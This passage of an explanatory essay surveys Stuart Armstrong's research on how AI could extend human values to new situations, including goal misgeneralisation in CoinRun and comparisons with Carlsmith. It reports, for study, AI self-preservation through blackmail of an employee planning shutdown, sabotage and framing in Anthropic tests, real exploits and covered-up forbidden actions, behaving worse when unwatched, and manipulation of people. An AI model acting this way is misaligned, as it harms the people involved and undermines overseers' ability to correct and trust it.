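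| The doubtful future is | d | p × d | Accept the extra risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse than a good one | 0.05 | 0.005 | No |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Worse than extinction | 1.5 | 0.15 | Yes |

Forecasters can try to estimate p, and engineers can try to estimate how dangerous the intervention is, but no observation can determine d. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the opposite kind, from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will relieve it, one will cure it completely, and one will kill the patient, but she can't tell the cure from the poison. She should prescribe the drug that only relieves the complaint. Jill lacks a fact about the drugs, but she knows how bad it would be for her patient to die. In Armstrong's cases, we might have all the facts about the emulations and still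 not know whether their world had lost a twentieth of its value or half.

A commenter objected that some of the futures on Armstrong's list seemed to increase the risk of extinction. This would spoil the question, because if letting such a future happen added more than 1% to the risk, anyone who wanted to avoid extinction would have a reason to intervene, whatever the value of d. Armstrong replied that the means of preventing these futures, perhaps heavy-handed action by an AI, could be even more dangerous. The commenter thought Armstrong could make the point more easily with examples that carry no such risk, like the teddies, and this seems right.

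### Letting people decide

Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah doubted that a safe AI would need to answer these questions. Armstrong considered their proposals in a follow-up, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* Byrnes suggested that the AI learn what people regard as normal and acceptable, and do nothing when a plan looks too strange. Armstrong objected that an AI's actions could look ordinary and have ordinary results, yet work by extraordinary means. For instance, the AI might persuade someone with an explanatory video whose colours hypnotise that particular viewer.

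Byrnes replied that he wanted the AI to judge the whole plan as the AI understood it, not as it would look to a human. Such an AI would know what the colours were for. This answers the objection about the video but not Armstrong's point about side effects. If nearly every plan has some strange consequence that a superintelligence can foresee, an AI that rejects strange plans will do almost nothing.

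Shah thought a well-motivated AI could simply tell people their options and ask which they preferred. If the answer depended on how the AI phrased the question, it could ask how they would like it phrased. Armstrong answered that the AI would first have to know which questions matter. Asking "Shall I move six cm to the right?" wastes time unless a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. A commenter replied that a well-meaning person could help an alien without catastrophic mistakes by being very careful until they had learned how the alien thinks. Armstrong doubted this would work if the alien were strange enough.

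The commenter has the stronger argument about everyday requests, because the AI can learn about cats. The harder cases are those where people have heard every version of the question and their answers still vary. Shah had said earlier that in such cases he would pick an option at random or take an average.

### How an unsettled question can have a wrong answer

Few people would be happy for an AI to toss a coin to decide whether to create two trillion people with lives barely worth living. Yet if our values don't settle the question, a random choice can't go against them. People who object to the coin toss therefore seem to think that the question has a right answer.

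Armstrong had met this difficulty in the 2019 agenda, where he wanted to check that the finished utility function wasn't a disaster. He admitted that this seemed "perverse and worrying", because it wasn't clear what standard he could use except the preferences already in the function. He answered that some preferences don't fit his method's format. For example, people fear a world that looks irresistible but is terrible underneath. This fear is less a comparison of two situations than a worry about how we choose between worlds. Armstrong therefore kept such worries outside the function and used them to judge it.

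This explains how a faithful construction could still be a disaster, but the worries are also human judgements and may be no more settled than our other judgements. On AXRP, Armstrong accepted that we use our values to judge whether values have extended well, and that we then have to extend those values too.

Armstrong gave a simpler answer in the same interview. Most people have never worked out how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, and he thinks that for them there is no correct figure. They could settle on many different figures, most of which would not lead to a world without art or living people. He would be satisfied with any extension that was "adequate, and survivable". On this view, an AI can still be wrong if it chooses a plainly bad extension. This explains the worst disasters well. It works less well for the repugnant conclusion, Armstrong's first example of how badly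 things could go, because some philosophers accept that conclusion after careful thought.

Armstrong says of that example that we might find the decisive argument too late and regret what we have done. If everyone who thought for long enough would find the argument convincing, our values had already settled the question and we hadn't worked out the answer. If it would convince only some people, depending on what they had read first, then regret is only one of the outcomes our thinking could have led to.

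But whichever is true, the AI acted before anyone had a chance to look for the argument. Most of us do have a settled preference against irreversible decisions about our whole future that nobody has thought through. Armstrong appeals to this preference repeatedly, and it probably best explains how an AI could go wrong on an unsettled question. It mainly supports waiting, though, and people who could have become emulations will die in the meantime.

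Armstrong had also asked whether a mistake about values could stay hidden for ever. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* he considered worlds that are terrible by our values in ways too complex for anyone to describe to us. He thought such worlds must be possible, but that an honest AI could at least tell us which value a world violated and how it had worked out that we held that value. Our values come from us, so he found it hard to see how anything could violate them in a way nobody could summarise. If there were several plausible ways to formalise our values, the AI could list those under which the world was bad. It would report that the larger population in the table is bad under average utilitarianism but not under total utilitarianism, and we would still have to choose between the two.

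### Not the same as moral uncertainty

The AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as not knowing which moral beliefs are correct, and suggests that AI systems simulate a "moral parliament" to represent the important views. This definition assumes that some moral beliefs are correct. Armstrong claims that on some questions our values don't contain an answer for us to be uncertain about.

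Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, illustrates the difference with a promise at a party. You may have promised to vote for Mary as party president, and then you learn that Fred has much better policies. In one version, you can't remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to promise nor clearly too drunk. A recording of the party would help in the first version but not in the second, because you already know all the relevant facts.

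According to Williams, trade-offs can be indeterminate too. Someone with a bag of goods to donate may know how much it would help at a charity for the homeless and how much at a charity for the arts, but there may still be no fact about how much art is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough. The share d in the extinction calculation seems to be indeterminate in the same way.

Suppose our values have two plausible extensions, one that puts d at 0 and one that puts it at 0.5. An AI that treats this as ordinary uncertainty might give each a probability of 50%. It would then expect d to be 0.25, multiply that by a p of 10% to get 0.025, and accept the extra risk of extinction. This is a reasonable bet if one of the two figures is correct. If neither is, the 50% is a weight that somebody chose rather than a probability. If they had given the higher figure a weight of 10% instead, the product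 would have been 0.005 and the AI would have refused the risk.

Philosophers disagree about how to act in such cases. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), Williams argued that a rational agent has to resolve the question arbitrarily, and that this choice then constrains its later ones. This is close to Shah's last resort but adds a requirement of consistency. It seems fine for someone with a bag of goods to give away, but harder to accept from an AI choosing for everybody.

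Armstrong's post fits both descriptions. He writes about missed arguments as if there were something to discover, and about underdefined values as if there might not be. The stakes can be enormous either way. If there is an argument to discover, more time and research could settle the matter. Otherwise, somebody will have to choose, and Armstrong leaves open who that should be.

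## Attempts to build AI that extends values well, 2022 to 2026

Armstrong had argued that a powerful AI would have to decide questions our values don't settle. From 2022 he tried to build AI that could decide them acceptably. By then he worked at Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, and had broadened his research from value extrapolation to concept extrapolation, the skill of extending any concept to new situations.

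*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, uses the concept of death to illustrate the wider skill of extending concepts to new situations. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always came with it. A police AI that still used this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally define death by the brain, and they would have to change the definition again if someone learned to repair brains. Armstrong's favourite moral example, which he gave on AXRP, is the sentence "all men are created equal". The people who wrote it did not have votes for women in mind, but he thinks the sentence leads fairly directly to them.

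### A game with two goals

Aligned AI had its AI look for several concepts that fit the training data instead of settling on the simplest. Its program, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses new, unlabelled data to find features that don't always occur together. Armstrong explained the idea with pictures of one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see the top and bottom digits as two features, but an AI could classify the pictures just as well by any single curve in either digit. A new picture of a zero above a one gives the AI a reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features.

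The company tested ACE on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with 100,000 training levels, then let ACE explore 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward. ACE produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person chose the coin after seeing a picture of success under each goal, and the agent then practised using its own estimate of that reward. The researchers tested each agent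 on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice between the goals | 71.70% |

An agent that keeps moving right will pick up many coins by accident, so the random agent is the right comparison. The standard agent beat it by less than four percentage points. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while ACE went back for the coin. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of all levels. The paper gives no score for an agent rewarded for coins in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many of those misses were due to the wrong goal and how many to lava. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes it only in outline.

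An easier way to fix CoinRun is to vary the coin's position during training. Rohin Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying it within the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent find the coin anywhere. But this works only if the designers already know what will vary. When they don't, ACE has a real advantage because it needs no rewards from the new levels.

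The game is very different from a moral question. There are only two goals, an agent can usually achieve both by getting the coin and then going right, and a mistake means missing one coin. The most important difference is that the designers always knew they wanted the coin, so a glance at two pictures was enough to pick the right goal. Someone shown a picture of each population in the repugnant conclusion would not know which to choose.

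### The programme of August 2026

In August 2026 Armstrong published a series of posts asking for colleagues, criticism and money for a research programme on what he now called value generalisation. He pointed out that anyone could already give a language model their passwords, their bank account and a note describing what they want. People don't, because they can't rely on it in situations that neither the note nor the model's training covered. He wants an AI that works until it is uncertain and then asks a good question, instead of continuing until it fails.

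Armstrong's programme has three stages, based partly on how people seem to extend their own values. First, an AI must recognise that a situation is new in a way that could matter to somebody's values. Almost every situation is new in some way, so the hard part is ignoring harmless novelty. An AI that could do this and then stop would already be useful.

Next, the AI must select the concepts that bear on the situation. How a situation is described can determine the verdict before any moral reasoning begins. A description that leaves out the central facts and dwells on minor ones can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal. An AI that chose its concepts well could also ask people better questions, because it could tell them what was at stake.

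In the last stage, the AI weighs the concepts, reaches a verdict and keeps checking that the concepts fit, with less and less human help. Armstrong thinks language models are already good at the weighing because they can draw on the whole philosophical literature, but this helps only if they start with the right concepts.

A commenter asked what the research would consist of and suggested training models on transcripts of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems. Armstrong said this was not the plan, though such transcripts would help with the last stage. He thinks people notice that a situation is strange without reasoning about it in words, and cited the psychologist Gary Klein's work on how experts make decisions. He did not want to share all the details. As a result, the posts explain what a successful AI would do much more clearly than how to build one.

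### Why moral concepts have to stay

Armstrong contrasts value generalisation with empirical generalisation, which means updating concepts so that they remain useful for predicting and influencing the world. For example, scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force. An AI might similarly find that it can predict everything it needs to from atoms, and drop the concept of a human. But an AI told to avoid human suffering can't drop "human" or "suffering" without abandoning the instruction, so it has to find something in its new model to replace them.

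In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) puts this more formally. Suppose an AI describes the world with features F and has a utility function U. When its model splinters, empirical generalisation means finding new features F′ that help it to maximise U. Value generalisation means finding a new utility function U′ as well as F′. In the boat race, an AI could discover through empirical generalisation that going round in circles earns the most points, but to generalise values it would also have to work out that nobody wanted that. The AI can test its empirical concepts against the world, but it can't confirm by observation that U′ is correct.

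This is a good account of why the problem is hard, although "cannot be discarded" is too strong as a description of people. We have largely given up honour in Homer's sense, and many of us think we were right to. Armstrong's point works better as a rule that AIs should not drop a moral concept just because it is no longer useful for prediction.

### Why asking people is not enough

A natural alternative is to have the AI rely on the uncoerced feedback of a well-informed human. Armstrong thinks this phrase is meaningful but that nobody can define it for every situation in which an AI would have to apply it. A person would learn nothing from a perfectly accurate list of the future positions of atoms, so the AI has to summarise, and it must decide what to include, such as whether to mention the suffering of insects. If it has concluded that insects don't suffer, it must choose between leaving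 them out and explaining its reasoning, which risks burying something more important.

"Uncoerced" is no easier to define. Threatening someone with a gun is plainly coercion. But if your child were about to die and there were no time to explain, you would want the AI to say so and tell you what to do, even though this would put you under enormous pressure. You would not want the AI to have arranged the emergency, or to have let it develop so that you would obey. You also would not want the AI to take over the world to make your feedback as well informed as possible. So the meaning of good feedback depends on most of our other values.

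Armstrong concludes that alignment can't be divided into simpler parts that engineers can solve separately. He had spent years looking for such parts, including a way to make an AI indifferent to being switched off, so that it has no reason to resist. Such an AI won't protect the off switch either, and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. People want an AI that respects the purpose of the switch, which already requires it to generalise.

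Armstrong's argument shows that asking people will not work unless the AI has some ability to generalise, but not how much it needs. He accepts that a method could in theory combine partial generalisation by the AI with human judgement. He doubts this will be enough, partly because he found several ways to break early proposals in which AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Others patched the proposals easily, but he doesn't think a method is safe just because nobody can currently find a flaw in it.

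### Pre-aligned AI

The most ambitious proposal in the series is the "pre-aligned" AI, whose morality is supposed to improve as its knowledge does. It would have a moral concept of a human, as a being whose interests count, and an empirical concept of a human, which helps explain the world. Its designers would link the two, so that if the empirical concept changed or broke up, the AI would look for the combination of new concepts that best continued the moral one.

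Armstrong imagines a fraudster who asks the AI to make some emails sound more professional. At first the AI treats this as copy-editing, but it stops helping once it learns that the emails are being used to cheat real people. The fraudster can invent another excuse, but the only lasting way around this is to keep the AI ignorant, and therefore weak. Honest users don't need to limit what it learns. To prevent anyone from simply removing the AI's moral concepts, Armstrong suggests designing it so that its other abilities break without them.

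A commenter could not see how anyone would verify that the AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that verification would follow from the design. With a good theory of generalisation, he said, researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. But a proof requires a standard for generalising well, and by his own account there is no ground truth for values.

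He also says that the AI would not have to settle fundamental ethics, because it would mostly act for an owner, and people broadly agree on the ethics of that role. It should obey the law, ask when it is unsure, and not defraud or deceive anyone. These rules are probably enough for an assistant that handles email, but they offer less protection in the cases that worried Armstrong in 2021. The AI chief executive served its shareholders, and the government banned the teddies only after the company had made some.

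### A safety method that makes AI more capable

Armstrong admits that the research is dangerous. An AI that learns how smiling relates to true happiness has to learn a lot about brains, hormones and behaviour, and how to change them. An algorithm that can carry a moral goal across a change of model can also carry any other goal across. He says he will look for a method that doesn't have this effect, but he isn't optimistic about finding one.

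Armstrong would still do the research early. He thinks companies could build very powerful AI without this ability but could not align it, so someone will have to develop the ability eventually, and that adding it to weak systems is safer than adding it to strong ones. He favours a company over an academic project because the results might have to stay secret and a company could choose who used them. An independent ethics board would own the company's intellectual property and could block dangerous uses. Armstrong expects investors and staff, including himself, to resist, and notes that the board would have little power if the staff could all leave and continue the work elsewhere. He would therefore let the board order a "pivot to immediate profit", in which the company gives up the dangerous work and makes money from safer ideas it had set aside.

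The case for starting early depends on Armstrong's belief that better capabilities don't lead to better value generalisation. If they do, waiting would do less harm than he thinks.

### Do language models already generalise?

Armstrong claims that language models lack strong generalisation, the mix of abilities that lets people plan and act in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He thinks this explains why the models have seemed close to general intelligence since 2022 without reaching it, and why experts, who can keep a model on course, get more out of it than amateurs.

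Armstrong supported the claim with a test based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. He gave the model Claude 5 Fable a disguised version, in which a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. The model's response defended the fellow's humanity. It even noted the resemblance to Diogenes and recommended using a plucked bird, but it did not mention that the fellow might be one.

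This was one prompt to one model. Armstrong says the wording was deliberately misleading, and many people would surely have read it the same way. A commenter added that people watching the scene would have seen a chicken, while the model had only a few words describing it. Armstrong replied that describing a scene correctly is itself an unsolved problem, and cited self-driving cars as evidence.

The models' test results seem to count against the broad claim. Armstrong himself writes that the models succeed on almost any benchmark, including those made of long tasks. Success on a long task normally suggests that a model can plan and keep track of what is going on, abilities he says the models lack.

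His explanation is that models pass benchmarks by finding simpler patterns than the ones the benchmarks were meant to test. This is sometimes true, but if it applies to every benchmark, no result could count against his view. He acknowledged in the comments that both sides can read the same evidence as strong confirmation of their views. Another commenter said that language models generalise worse than people, but not by as much as critics tend to assume.

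Armstrong says the programme doesn't depend on the claim. If AIs are learning to generalise, the research becomes more urgent, because their values need to keep up. It also becomes less risky, because it wouldn't give AI an ability that it would otherwise lack. Researchers might also be able to study how the models generalise and copy the method.

A different commenter questioned whether values need a separate solution. The commenter argued that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they should also pick up human ways of extending values and become uncertain in roughly the places where people would have to stop and think. On this view, models start out about as well aligned as people are, which includes behaving worse when nobody is watching, and later training can weaken that alignment. A partial answer in Armstrong's series is that a model may be able to work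 out what people would approve of without making that its goal.

### How far trained values carry

Some evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which an AI could achieve its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the AI learns from company emails that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it the chance to try blackmail. The other two offered chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

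| Extra training | Approximate size, in tokens (pieces of words) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also show ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

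The advice looked much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did best overall on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training on test-like cases improved the test scores but did not carry over to the audits. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

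In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test was not named Claude. The commenter may be right that models inherit their behaviour from human writing, but that writing includes villains as well as ordinary people.

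These results suggest that training can teach an AI more than the cases it has seen. They provide much less evidence about morally underdefined situations, because almost everyone already agrees that an AI should not blackmail people. Kutasov and colleagues showed that a settled value can carry over to an unfamiliar setting, but they did not test whether a model extends an unsettled value acceptably.

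AI systems sometimes violate even settled values. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, partly to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

### Philosophy as a way of generalising

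Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf, had described the same problem in January 2026. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that philosophy is one of the main ways people extend their concepts to new cases, and that AIs will have to do a lot of it. We start with intuitions about familiar cases, propose a principle, test it on stranger cases, and revise either the principle or the intuition, whichever seems less secure.

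He calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no correct answer. It isn't clear, for example, that there is a single right way to extend our existing morality to medical experiments on pigs. We may still care a great deal that an AI extends it our way, even if we can't say what our way is and different people would extend it differently.

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default, whereas Armstrong doubts that current kinds of model will. They agree that an AI could know how people would extend their values and not act on that knowledge. Carlsmith thinks the disposition may be especially hard to train in ethics, because there is never any empirical feedback. Researchers can eventually check a forecast against what happens, but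 even if people come to agree on a moral question, they could still be wrong.

Armstrong's main example of a dangerous case is manipulation. AIs will become far better at predicting how people respond to what AIs tell them, and our ideas about the difference between honest persuasion and manipulation developed among people of roughly similar ability. An AI could not always ask us whether something counts as manipulation, because the situation might be too complicated for us to understand, there might not be time, or our answer might depend on how the AI asked. Armstrong had described this last difficulty in 2020.

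Carlsmith doesn't think most philosophical mistakes are so serious, because whatever makes a case unclear often makes it matter less. Someone who values life might not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, but the pattern lacks much of what they value in living things. This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's 2021 claim that unclear cases can have almost unlimited stakes. Carlsmith's argument is plausible for the computer pattern but much less so for whole brain emulations, which are unclear cases of survival and could be all that is left of the people they copy.

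He also thinks an AI's concepts only have to hold up under the pressure the AI actually puts on them. An AI that tries to be honest, but not as honest as possible, has less reason to search for strange cases where the concept breaks down. And the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, can be recognised as wrong without sophisticated philosophy. He would therefore first build AIs that follow instructions and don't try to escape human control, and then use their help with the harder philosophical questions. Manipulation can't be left until then, because those first AIs will already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.
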